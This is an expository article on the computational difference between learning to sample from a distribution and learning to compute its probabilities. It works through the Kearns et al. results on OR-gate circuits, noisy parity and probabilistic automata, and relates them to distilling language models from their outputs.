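# Learning to sample from a distribution and learning to compute its probabilities, with what each means for copying a language model

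## Sampling a distribution and computing its probabilities

A computer program can represent a probability distribution in two ways. A generator turns random bits into outcomes, each appearing as often as the distribution requires. An evaluator takes an outcome and returns its probability. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, studied whether a learning algorithm that sees only examples from an unknown distribution can efficiently produce either kind of program. They found that for some families of distributions, an efficient algorithm can produce a generator but, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can produce an evaluator. Later work found other families that are easy to evaluate but infeasible to sample.

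The distinction matters for copying language models. These programs assign probabilities to pieces of text and generate text by sampling from those probabilities. Someone without access to a model's internals can still send it queries and train a second model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Some interfaces return only text, while others also return probabilities. The goal may be a student that generates text or one that computes the probability of a given sentence.

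### A three-bit example

Flip two fair coins and write down 0 or 1 for each. Then write a third bit, the parity of the other two: 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This recipe is a generator. The same distribution as a table of probabilities looks like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 1/4 |
| 011 | 1/4 |
| 101 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 1/4 |
| 001, 010, 100, 111 | 0 each |

A program that looks up its input in the table is an evaluator. This is practical for three bits, but for 100 bits (99 coins and their parity) the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than 10³⁰, even though the recipe is only a few lines longer. In this case an evaluator can avoid the table because every possible outcome has an even number of ones. It can count the ones and return 1/2⁹⁹ if the count is even and 0 if it is odd. However, a distribution with a short recipe is not guaranteed to have such a shortcut.

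### The definitions of 1994

Kearns and colleagues work with strings of n bits and with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit is small if its size is below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A class of distributions has polynomial-size generators if every distribution D in it has a small circuit that takes a polynomial number of random input bits and outputs n bits distributed exactly according to D. In the three-bit example, this circuit has two input bits and one parity gate. The class has polynomial-size evaluators if every D in it has a small circuit that takes an n-bit string y and outputs D[y], the probability of y, in binary.

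The learning algorithm is given a class of distributions and must learn an unknown member, D. Its only information about D comes from a sampling oracle, GEN(D), which returns one fresh outcome from D per call. Each call takes one time step. The algorithm also receives an error tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. It must output a circuit whose distribution lies within ε of D, which Kearns and colleagues call an ε-good generator or an ε-good evaluator. The class is efficiently learnable with a generator if some algorithm outputs an ε-good generator with probability at least 1 − δ, for every D in the class, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Learnability with an evaluator is defined the same way, except that the algorithm outputs an ε-good evaluator.

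The circuit may take any form, so a learner need not recover the mechanism that produced the data. The learner must, however, succeed on every D in the class. If the class held a single distribution, the learner could output the right circuit without drawing a sample. Hardness results in this field are therefore always about families of distributions, and they do not establish how hard any particular member is to learn.

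A learner can fail to produce an evaluator because no small evaluator exists, or because one exists but takes too long to find from samples. The first may be true of some classes in the 1994 paper, even though all of them have polynomial-size generators.

The terms have since changed. Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, note that "learning a generator" is now usually called "learning-to-sample". Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022), in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, call learning an evaluator "density modelling".

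### Two measures of closeness

The ε in the 1994 definitions refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a target D and a hypothesis H it is

KL(D‖H) = Σ D[y] · log₂(D[y] / H[y]),

with the sum running over all strings y. The log-loss of H on an outcome is −log₂ of the probability that H gives it, and the KL divergence is the expected extra log-loss from using H in place of D. It also has a meaning in data compression: it is the average number of bits wasted by someone who compresses outcomes of D with a code designed for H.

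Suppose the target D is the three-bit example and the hypothesis is the uniform distribution, which gives all eight strings probability 1/8. Each of the four strings D can produce contributes 1/4 × log₂((1/4)/(1/8)) = 1/4 to the divergence, and the other four contribute nothing, so the divergence is 1 bit. A code for the uniform distribution uses three bits per string, one more than D requires. For strings of n bits, the uniform hypothesis has a divergence of at most n, and Kearns and colleagues use n as the baseline for judging whether a learner does better than guessing.

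Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |D[y] − H[y]| over all strings y. In the example, the event "an even number of ones" has probability 1 under the target and 1/2 under the uniform guess. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is 1/2.

These measures can rank copies differently. Suppose a hypothesis omits 110 and gives 000, 011 and 101 probability 1/3 each. Its total variation distance from the target is ½ × (3 × 1/12 + 1/4) = 1/4, half that of the uniform guess. But its KL divergence is infinite, because it gives probability zero to a string that the target produces a quarter of the time. Total variation distance measures only how much probability is in the wrong place. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, but the omitted string shows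 that the converse is false. The guarantee follows from a bound that Kearns and colleagues quote, which says that total variation distance is at most ln 2 times the square root of the KL divergence in bits.

Recent papers often use total variation instead. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) uses it in its definition and measures it after fixing the training data, so a learner can't satisfy the definition by memorizing. In the 100-bit example, a generator could store a million samples and repeat them at random. It would output only valid strings, but its distance from the target would be almost 1, because a million is a negligible share of the 2⁹⁹ valid strings.

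### Why computing time is the whole difference

With unlimited time, either program yields the other. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, gives the conversions. To sample with an evaluator, go through the outcomes in a fixed order while keeping a running total of their probabilities, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and output the outcome at which the total passes it. To evaluate with a generator that uses r random bits, run it on all 2ʳ settings of those bits and count:

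probability of y = (number of settings that produce y) / 2ʳ.

The three-bit example has four settings, and each yields a different string, so each of those strings has probability 1/4. The 100-bit version has 2⁹⁹ settings, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 20 trillion years to try them all. A generator and an evaluator for the same distribution therefore contain the same information, and differ only in how long it takes to extract that information.

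This is also why the definitions have to limit running time. Pirnay and colleagues require every generator and evaluator to run in polynomial time, "to avoid any complexity-theoretic loopholes". Without that rule, a learner could wrap the counting loop around a generator and submit the result as an evaluator. The bound on circuit size prevents this in the 1994 definitions.

A stronger kind of evaluator would make sampling easy. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call a distribution computable if a program can efficiently find the cumulative probability of any string, meaning the total probability of all strings up to and including it in dictionary order. Given such a program, a sampler can draw a random number and find the matching string by repeatedly halving the set of candidates, which takes about 100 steps for 100-bit strings. The evaluators of 1994 return only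 the probability of one string at a time, not the cumulative probabilities that halving requires. Distributions that are easy to evaluate but infeasible to sample have an efficient evaluator of the 1994 kind but no efficient program for cumulative probabilities.

### Counting problems and cryptographic assumptions

The probability of an outcome is the number of random inputs that produce it divided by a power of two, so computing it exactly is a counting problem. The class #P ("sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions when any proposed solution is easy to check. The standard example is counting how many of the 2ᵐ assignments to a logical formula's m true-or-false variables make it true. This is at least as hard as deciding whether any satisfying assignment exists, which is NP-complete. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything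 in #P.

A tiny program can serve as a generator that sets the m variables at random and outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Its probability of outputting 1 is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute this probability exactly for every such generator could solve the counting problem. Ten thousand runs of the generator, however, estimate the probability to within about a percentage point. The #P-hardness of exact evaluation does not rule out a useful approximation, and whether one exists depends on the case.

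Other hardness results rest on cryptographic assumptions. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. As Bogdanov and Trevisan explain, encryption and digital signatures are possible only if one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, and a proof would imply that P differs from NP. Researchers therefore assume that one-way functions exist, or that a specific problem is hard, and derive consequences.

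Pirnay and colleagues give a common version of the derivation, which is by contradiction. Let f be a function with a one-bit answer that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict from random examples. Each sample from their distribution is a random string x followed by f(x), and so is a random example of f. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn an evaluator for this distribution. It could then predict f on a new x by using the evaluator to compute the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1, and choosing the bit with the larger probability. If the evaluator is within total variation distance ε of the true distribution, the prediction is wrong for at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. This contradicts the assumption about f, so no such efficient learner exists.

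The argument does not carry over to generators, because a generator outputs both an x and its answer, and we can't choose the x. Pirnay and colleagues therefore list the one-bit case as hard to learn with an evaluator but not necessarily with a generator. Proving that learning with a generator is hard requires stronger ingredients, as Kearns and colleagues noted in 1994.

### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence is a product:

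p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Each factor is a next-token probability, the probability of a token given the text before it. Tewari notes that the identity is exact. A model that defines the probability of a sequence in this way is autoregressive, and virtually all large language models are. In the three-bit example, the factors for 101 are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, since the first two bits determine the third, and their product is 1/4.

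At each step, the neural network produces one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the next-token probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To generate a sequence, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same autoregressive model can also compute the probability of a given sequence. The program feeds the sequence in and multiplies together the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

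Deployed systems often sample from an altered version of the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the probabilities above become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third token never appears. Nucleus (top-p) sampling does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p. Someone who collects text from such a system is sampling the altered distribution.

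The model is also limited as an evaluator, because it computes the probability of one token sequence at a time, and the same text can correspond to many sequences. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. The probability of the text is the sum over all the splits, which is #P-hard to compute in general. In practice the standard split usually holds nearly all the probability, though they found a rare word for which it held 0.04% and another split held over 99%. The same difficulty arises for broader events, such as producing a sequence of a given length. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the total probability of all such sequences is #P-hard to compute exactly, even when every next-token probability is easy to compute. The proof uses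 an autoregressive model that outputs a random assignment to a formula, token by token, and stops at once if the assignment satisfies it. The chance of stopping at that length is again proportional to the number of satisfying assignments.

### What the copier observes and what the copy can do

For someone copying a distribution, the signal and the purpose vary separately.

| | The copy can sample | The copy can evaluate |
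|---|---|---|
| **The copier observes samples** | Learning with a generator, as defined in 1994 | Learning with an evaluator, as defined in 1994 |
| **The copier observes probabilities** | A student trained on next-token probabilities and used to write | The same student, used to compute the probability of given text |

Kearns and colleagues vary what the copy can do, but every learner in their paper sees only samples from GEN(D), never probabilities. Their positive results extend to a copier who also sees probabilities, since that copier can ignore them, but their hardness results may not. For example, when the distribution is over strings x followed by f(x), a copier who can ask for the probability of any outcome can choose any x and find f(x) by asking about x followed by 0 and x followed by 1. A copier with only random samples can't choose x.

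Copiers of language models also choose their prompts, whereas GEN(D) takes no input. Pirnay and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for functions, between a learner that receives random examples and one that picks its own inputs. The second can imitate the first by picking at random, so its access is at least as strong. A copier who collects only text may therefore still learn more than the 1994 model allows.

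Learning to sample and learning to compute probabilities are less separate for language models than for circuits, because an autoregressive student does both. Even a student trained only on sampled text assigns a probability to any token sequence, and it samples its own text from those same probabilities. If it is an ε-good generator, it is therefore also an ε-good evaluator. So if a family of distributions is efficiently learnable with a generator but not with an evaluator, no efficient method of training an autoregressive student on samples can learn to sample from every distribution in the family, and an efficient learner that succeeds must produce a generator that isn't autoregressive.

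## OR-gate circuits: easy to learn to sample, hard to evaluate exactly

An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Kearns and colleagues begin with distributions generated by circuits of OR gates. They give an efficient algorithm that reconstructs a circuit exactly from its outputs alone, so the reconstructed circuit is a perfect generator. They also prove that computing the exact probability of a given output is #P-hard, even when the full circuit is known.

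### The distributions

Independent fair coin flips set the hidden bits to 0 or 1. These bits feed n OR gates, each with at most k inputs, and a bit may feed any number of gates. One sample consists of the n outputs, and the learner never sees the hidden bits or the wiring. Kearns and colleagues call the distribution of these outputs a k-OR distribution. Because each gate has at most k inputs, the circuit needs at most kn hidden bits.

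Gates that share a hidden bit have correlated outputs. Any number of gates can share a bit, so a correlation can involve many gates even when k is only 3. Learning to sample is easy when every gate has many inputs. A gate with k inputs outputs 0 with probability 1/2ᵏ, so if every gate has more than log₂(2n²/ε) inputs, the circuit outputs all ones nearly every time. A learner can then succeed with a program that puts almost all the probability on that string. For 100 gates and ε = 0.01, 21 inputs per gate are enough.

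### One output's probability reveals a count

The hardness proof (Theorem 1 of the 1994 paper) starts from monotone 2-CNF formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses of the form "xᵢ or xⱼ", with no negations, and all the clauses must hold. Counting the satisfying assignments of such a formula is #P-complete, even though it is trivial to find one by making every variable true.

For formulas with m variables, Kearns and colleagues build a single circuit. It has a hidden bit xᵢ for each variable and a further hidden bit zᵢⱼ for each pair of variables. Every pair also gets two gates:

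- a control gate wᵢⱼ, whose only input is zᵢⱼ, so that it copies that bit
- a clause gate yᵢⱼ, which computes "zᵢⱼ or xᵢ or xⱼ"

No gate has more than three inputs. The output string that encodes a formula has every clause gate set to 1, the control gates of the pairs in the formula set to 0, and all other control gates set to 1.

The control gates determine every z bit. If zᵢⱼ is 1, the clause gate outputs 1 whatever xᵢ and xⱼ are, so that pair imposes no condition. If zᵢⱼ is 0, the clause gate outputs 1 only when xᵢ or xⱼ is 1, which is the clause in the formula. The circuit therefore produces the string exactly when the z bits take their one correct setting and the x bits satisfy the formula. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so

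probability of the string = 1/2^(m(m−1)/2) × (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ.

For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", which has three variables, the circuit has six hidden bits and six gates. The relevant output string has w₁₂ = 0, w₂₃ = 0, w₁₃ = 1 and all three clause gates at 1. The z bits take the required setting with probability 1/8. If x₂ is 1, all four settings of x₁ and x₃ satisfy the formula. If x₂ is 0, only x₁ = x₃ = 1 does. Five of the eight assignments therefore satisfy the formula, so the string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone who can compute that probability can multiply it by 64 to get the number of satisfying assignments.

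The circuit depends only on the number of variables, and the formula is encoded in the string. A small evaluator for this one circuit could therefore be used to count the satisfying assignments of any monotone 2-CNF formula with m variables. The 1994 definition requires only that small evaluators exist, not that anyone can find them, so ruling them out takes a slightly stronger assumption than that counting is hard for ordinary algorithms. As Tewari restates it, the assumption is that #P does not have polynomial-size circuits. k-OR distributions have small generators, but under this assumption they do not in general have small exact evaluators when k is at least 3.

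### Counting hidden bits from the outputs

The learning algorithm (Theorem 2) relies on the fact that a group of gates all output 0 exactly when every hidden bit that feeds any of them is 0. If the union of the gates' input sets contains u bits, this has probability 1/2ᵘ. The learner can therefore find u by counting how often the group is all zero in its samples. A rough estimate of the probability is enough to find u exactly, because u is a whole number and neighbouring values of u give probabilities that differ by a factor of two.

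Suppose two OR gates have two inputs each. Each gate outputs 0 a quarter of the time whether or not they share an input, so the learner has to look at both outputs together. If the gates share one input, their outputs depend on three bits, and both are 0 with probability 1/8. If they share none, their outputs depend on four bits, and the probability is 1/16. In 1,600 samples, the learner should therefore see two zeros about 200 times if the gates share an input and about 100 times if they don't. The standard deviation is only about 10 to 13, so a cut-off at 150 will almost always give the right answer.

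Inclusion-exclusion gives the size of the overlap. Two input sets of size 2 whose union has size 3 share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. The same principle works for three or more sets, using the sizes of their unions.

Comparing gates in pairs does not always show which inputs they share. Suppose the first gate reads hidden bits a and b, and the second reads b and c. A third two-input gate that shares one input with each of them could read either a and c, or b and a new bit d.

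| Event | Third gate reads a and c | Third gate reads b and d |
|---|---|---|
| A given gate outputs 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A given pair of gates both output 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All three gates output 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Only the last row distinguishes the circuits. With a and c, three bits feed the three gates. With b and d, there are four.

### Adding one gate at a time

The learner rebuilds the circuit one gate at a time. Before adding a gate, it groups the hidden bits found so far into blocks of bits that feed exactly the same gates. Bits in the same block are interchangeable, so to connect the new gate, the learner only needs the number of inputs that come from each block. If the gate has more inputs than the blocks account for, the learner creates new hidden bits for the rest.

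A block's definition refers to every gate so far, including the gates its bits do not feed. Measuring the block's overlap with the new gate directly could therefore mean waiting for hundreds of gates to output 0 together, which would essentially never happen. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by showing that at most k of the earlier gates are enough to pick out any block. They start with the inputs of one gate that the block feeds, of which there are at most k. As long as this set contains bits from outside the block, some other gate separates at least one of them from the block, and they keep only the bits on the block's side of that gate. Each step removes at least one bit, so the process ends after at most k gates, including the first.

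Including the new gate, the learner considers at most k + 1 gates together. For k = 3, that is at most four gates with at most 12 inputs among them, so the gates all output 0 with probability at least 1/4,096, however many gates the circuit has.

For larger k, a theorem that Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky proved in *Inclusion-exclusion* (1996) further reduces the number of gates the learner must consider at a time. In this setting, the overlaps among at most 2 log₂ k + 2 gates determine all the larger overlaps. For k = 16, the learner can work with 10 gates at a time instead of 17. It measures these smaller overlaps and tries each possible way of connecting the new gate until one matches all the measurements.

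With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes no mistakes. In that case, its finished circuit is identical to the original except for the names of the hidden bits, so the KL divergence is exactly zero.

### The cost of learning

Kearns and colleagues give the running time as

O(n² · (2k)^(2k + log₂ k + 1) · (log₂² k + log(n/δ))).

Doubling the number of gates multiplies this by about four. The permitted failure probability δ appears only inside a logarithm, so requiring high reliability adds little. The error tolerance ε does not appear, because the learner reconstructs the circuit exactly.

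The dependence on k is much steeper. The middle factor is 4,096 for k = 2, about 4.8 million for k = 3 and about 8.6 billion for k = 4, largely because all-zero events become rarer as the gates gain inputs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed k, and also when k grows with n up to roughly log n / log log n.

The method extends to some circuits with unreliable connections. Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Exact Inference of Hidden Structure from Sample Data in Noisy-OR Networks*, study gates in which an input of 1 may fail to switch the gate on, with a probability that depends on the connection. They again recover the wiring gate by gate, for most values of the probability that a hidden bit is 1. Their method requires limits on the number of inputs per gate and on the failure probabilities. Without suitable limits, the wiring may be impossible to recover. They give an example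 of two different networks, with only three distinct failure probabilities, whose outputs have the same distribution. No number of samples can tell these networks apart, but a learner that chose the wrong one would still sample from the correct distribution. Kearns and Mansour describe their results as "primarily of theoretical interest", since few real systems would meet the conditions.

### Why the rebuilt circuit does not help with evaluation

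As Kearns and Mansour note, two distributions are identical if they give every group of outputs the same probability of being all zero. Anyone who knows the circuit's wiring can compute these probabilities by counting the bits that feed each group. Other probabilities are hard to compute, even though the all-zero probabilities determine them.

The reason is the number of terms. In the two-gate example with a shared input, the probability that both gates output 1 is

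1 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8.

This calculation starts from 1, subtracts the probability that each gate is 0, and adds back the probability that both are 0, which it has subtracted twice. For a string with j ones, the sum has 2ʲ terms, one for each subset of the gates that output 1. Strings with few ones are therefore easy to evaluate, but a string with 100 ones requires more than 10³⁰ terms. Under the assumption about #P, the hardness proof implies that no efficient algorithm works for every circuit and string. The learner's measurements avoid this problem because they involve only small groups of gates.

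### Exact and approximate evaluation

The hardness theorem rules out exact learning with an evaluator. At a KL divergence of zero, the hypothesis assigns every string the same probability as the target does, so a learner that achieved it would output small exact evaluators, which do not exist under the assumption about #P. For exact learning, an efficient algorithm can therefore learn a generator but not an evaluator.

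Ordinary learning with an evaluator is less demanding, because it allows an error of ε. An evaluator can be badly wrong about some strings and still be ε-good if those strings have little total probability. The hardness proof relies on strings that encode formulas, and for 50 variables all of these strings together have a probability of less than one in 100 billion. Choosing an ε small enough to expose errors on them would not make the proof apply to ordinary learning, because the learner's permitted running time grows with 1/ε.

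The circuit in the proof has a simple approximate evaluator when m is large. For 50 variables, the circuit has 50 + 1,225 = 1,275 hidden bits, and the evaluator returns 0 for any string the circuit cannot produce and 1/2¹²⁷⁵ for every other string. To test whether the circuit can produce a string, the evaluator sets to 0 every hidden bit that feeds a gate whose output in the string is 0, sets the rest to 1, and checks whether the circuit outputs the string.

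The program's answer is exactly right whenever only one setting of the hidden bits produces the string, which is true of nearly every sample. The z bits can be read from the control gates. If zᵢⱼ, xᵢ and xⱼ are all 0, the clause gate outputs 0, which shows that both x bits are 0. Any x bit that equals 1 can then be identified from a clause gate that pairs it with a known 0 and has zᵢⱼ = 0. This can fail only if some variable has no partner with xⱼ = 0 and zᵢⱼ = 0. Each possible partner qualifies with probability 1/4, so the chance of failure is at most m(3/4)^(m−1), or about 4 in 100,000 for 50 variables. In those cases the program's answer is too low by a factor of at most 2⁵⁰, which adds at most 50 bits of log-loss, so the KL divergence is below 0.002 bits. The program's values add up to slightly less than 1, but rescaling them to sum to 1 only lowers the divergence.

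This evaluator works only because it is allowed to fail on rare strings. Approximation alone would not be enough, because for some monotone formulas it is NP-hard to estimate the number of satisfying assignments even to within an exponential factor. The argument also covers only the circuits in the proof, and the theorem leaves open whether other k-OR circuits have small approximate evaluators. Kearns and colleagues therefore call it only "unlikely" that anyone can efficiently learn the class with an evaluator.

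De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, in *Learning from satisfying assignments*, cite the 1994 paper as showing that simple circuits of OR gates can generate distributions that are "hard to learn". For small k, however, these distributions can be learned with a generator, and the 1994 paper does not prove that learning them with an approximate evaluator is hard. Their own results concern a different distribution built from the same formulas. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions about digital signatures, that it is infeasible for a learner given random satisfying assignments of an unknown monotone 2-CNF formula to produce more. In circuit terms, this learner sees the hidden bits, but only when every OR gate outputs 1, so it never observes the zero outputs that the 1994 algorithm needs to find the wiring.

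The OR-gate theorem rules out a small autoregressive student that matches every k-OR distribution exactly, because such a student would be an exact evaluator, but it leaves open whether a small student could match them closely.

Some hardness results do cover approximate evaluators. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) considers Bayes nets, which describe how each of a set of random variables depends on others. It proves that using samples to produce an approximate evaluator for a chosen subset of the variables is computationally hard in general. The proof uses the fact that estimating the total variation distance between two distributions is hard when they are given only by programs that sample them, but easy with approximate evaluators for both. The outputs of an OR circuit are also a subset of the variables in a Bayes net, where the remaining variables are the hidden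 bits, but the proof uses more general circuits and so does not show whether the OR-gate case is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove their own separation for approximate evaluators at the end of the 1994 paper, using a different, artificial class of distributions.

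## Parity distributions, with and without noise

If the gates of the last section compute parities instead of ORs, exact evaluation becomes easy. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that recovers any such distribution exactly, as both a generator and an evaluator. They then add random noise to a single output bit. A small evaluator still exists, but under a widely used assumption, no efficient algorithm can find one from samples. It appears to be an open question whether an efficient algorithm can find a generator.

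### Parity gates without noise

A parity gate adds its inputs modulo 2, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A parity distribution comes from the same kind of circuit as a k-OR distribution, but with parity gates instead of OR gates and without a small limit on the number of inputs to each gate.

Suppose there are three hidden bits a, b and c, and four outputs:

y₁ = a + b, y₂ = b + c, y₃ = a + c, y₄ = a + b + c.

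The first two outputs are independent, uniformly random bits. Adding them cancels b and leaves a + c, so y₃ always equals y₁ + y₂. The fourth output can't be a sum of the first three, because every such sum contains an even number of hidden bits and y₄ contains three, so y₄ is also uniformly random and independent of the others.

Every output bit of a parity distribution is either a sum of earlier outputs or a fair coin flip independent of them. Each output is a sum of hidden bits, which are fair coin flips, so adding outputs together either cancels every hidden bit or leaves a sum that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If adding some selection of earlier outputs to yᵢ cancels every hidden bit, yᵢ equals the sum of that selection. Otherwise, the earlier outputs give no information about yᵢ.

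The learning algorithm (Theorem 8 of the 1994 paper) takes the outputs in order. For each one it looks for coefficients u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, each 0 or 1, such that

yᵢ = u₁y₁ + … + uᵢ₋₁yᵢ₋₁ (mod 2).

Each sample gives one linear equation in the coefficients. For y₃, a sample that begins 101 gives u₁ = 1, and one that begins 011 gives u₂ = 1. For y₄, the samples 1010 and 1011 agree on the first three bits but differ on the fourth, so no coefficients fit both, and the learner records y₄ as a coin flip. Gaussian elimination, which eliminates one unknown at a time, solves larger systems in polynomial time. Few samples are needed, because a wrong set of coefficients satisfies each new equation with probability 1/2. For 100 output bits, the chance that any wrong set fits all of 120 samples is less than one in a million.

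In the example, the learned program flips coins for y₁, y₂ and y₄ and computes y₃ as y₁ + y₂. This is a different circuit from the original, but it has the same output distribution, so the KL divergence is zero. The program also gives an evaluator. If ℓ of the output bits are coins, then

probability of y = 1/2^ℓ if y satisfies every equation the learner found, and 0 otherwise.

With ℓ = 3, the string 1011 has probability 1/8 because 1 + 0 = 1, and 1111 has probability 0 because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. The learned program is autoregressive and assigns each next bit a probability of 1/2, 0 or 1.

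By Theorem 8, some efficient algorithm succeeds, but the usual way of training a neural network may not. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoregressive networks, including Transformers, on samples from distributions with a hidden global parity. In one test, the samples were 7-by-7 grids of check bits from a quantum error-correcting code. When the error rate was above about 0.109, the network failed to learn the overall parity of the grid. Parity is hard to learn because random strings with an even number of ones cannot be told apart from completely random strings without examining every bit. In a simplified model, Kumar and colleagues show that the gradient toward the parity rule shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. Their general proof covers training that relies on approximate averages, each over a limited number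 of bits. They note that the link between gradient descent and learning from averages can fail when training batches are small.

### Adding noise

The noisy distribution has a simpler form. The first n − 1 bits, called x, are independent fair coins. The last bit is the parity of the bits of x in a secret subset S, except that noise flips it with probability η, a number between 0 and 1/2. If f_S(x) is the correct parity, the distribution is

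D_S[x, y] = (1 − η)/2^(n−1) if y = f_S(x), and η/2^(n−1) otherwise.

Anyone who knows S can write a short generator and a short evaluator from this formula. The learner's only difficulty is finding S.

Gaussian elimination no longer works, because a single wrong equation can make the solution wrong. With 1,000 random bits the learner needs about 1,000 equations, and at η = 0.1 the probability that all of them are correct is less than 10⁻⁴⁵. For strings of 100 bits, the parity of the true subset matches about 90% of the last bits, and that of a wrong subset matches about half. So 500 samples contain enough information to tell the true subset from all the others, but there are 2⁹⁹ subsets to try.

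Kearns and colleagues therefore rely on the noisy parity assumption that, for some constant η between 0 and 1/2, no efficient algorithm learns parity functions from uniformly random inputs when noise flips each label independently with probability η.

No one has proved that learning parities from noisy samples is hard. A proof would imply that P differs from NP, since a proposed subset can be checked quickly against the samples. The evidence for hardness is that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm. Juba (2018), in *On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources*, notes that the problem is closely related to decoding random linear codes, an old open problem in coding theory. He also notes that learners that use only approximate averages of the data, which include most known methods for handling noisy labels, provably fail. The best known algorithm, due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman,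 takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is faster than trying every subset but far from polynomial. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still cites it as the best known.

Researchers now also use stronger forms of the assumption. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) assumes that no efficient algorithm can even distinguish noisy parity labels from random bits. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) assumes a specific lower bound on the running time when the noise rate is extremely close to 1/2. The assumption concerns ordinary samples. *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Sweke, Seifert and colleagues, 2020) explains that efficient quantum algorithms exist for learners that receive each example as a quantum superposition over all inputs.

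### The two-track automaton

Kearns and colleagues state their hardness theorem for probabilistic finite automata. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it emits a 0 or a 1, with probabilities that depend on its state, and the emitted bit determines the next state.

To produce D_S, the automaton keeps track of the parity so far. It has an "even" track and an "odd" track, with one state on each track for each position in the string. It starts on the even track and emits each bit of x with probability 1/2. Emitting a 1 at a position in S switches tracks, and any other bit leaves the track unchanged. For three random bits, S = {1, 3} and η = 0.1, the machine is as follows:

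| Current track | Bit 1 (in S) | Bit 2 (not in S) | Bit 3 (in S) | Last bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 → even, 1 → odd | 0 → even, 1 → even | 0 → even, 1 → odd | 0 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.1 |
| Odd | (not reachable) | 0 → odd, 1 → odd | 0 → odd, 1 → even | 1 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 |

If the machine emits 1, 0, 0, it moves to the odd track after the first bit and stays there, so its last bit is 1 with probability 0.9. If it emits 1, 0, 1, it returns to the even track, and the last bit is probably 0.

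For strings of n bits, the machine needs at most 2n states. Each string follows exactly one path through them, so its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path. Every automaton of this kind therefore has a small exact evaluator, unlike the OR circuits.

Abe and Warmuth had already shown that learning probabilistic automata is hard, but only for large alphabets and for learners that must output an automaton. Theorem 16 of the 1994 paper shows that, under the noisy parity assumption, no efficient algorithm learns these distributions with an evaluator, even when the alphabet has just two symbols and the evaluator can take any form.

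### Using an evaluator to predict the parity

The proof is the first section's argument about one-bit functions, with noisy labels. Noisy examples of an unknown parity function, with each label written after its input x, are exactly samples from D_S. A learner for D_S turns them into an evaluator E, and the larger of E[x0] and E[x1] again gives the predicted last bit for a new x.

The remaining step is to show that a small KL divergence makes this prediction reliable. The divergence splits into a part for x and a part for the last bit given x, averaged over all x, and neither part can be negative. For a particular x, let q be the share of E[x0] + E[x1] that E gives to the wrong last bit. The last bit then contributes

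η · log₂(η/q) + (1 − η) · log₂((1 − η)/(1 − q)).

This is zero when q = η and grows as q moves away from η. The prediction can be wrong only if q is at least 1/2. At q = 1/2 the expression equals 1 − H(η), where

H(η) = −η · log₂ η − (1 − η) · log₂(1 − η)

is the entropy of the noise in bits. If the predictions were wrong for more than a fraction ε of inputs, the KL divergence would therefore exceed ε(1 − H(η)). An evaluator whose divergence is at most **ε(1 − H(η))** must predict f_S correctly for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, which contradicts the noisy parity assumption. Kearns and colleagues only sketch this calculation, and Juba works it out in an appendix.

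At η = 0.1, H(η) is about 0.469, so 1 − H(η) is about 0.531. A divergence of 0.01 × 0.531, or about 0.005 bits, is small enough for the learner to predict 99% of parities correctly. Since η is constant, this threshold is a constant times ε, and the learner still runs in polynomial time.

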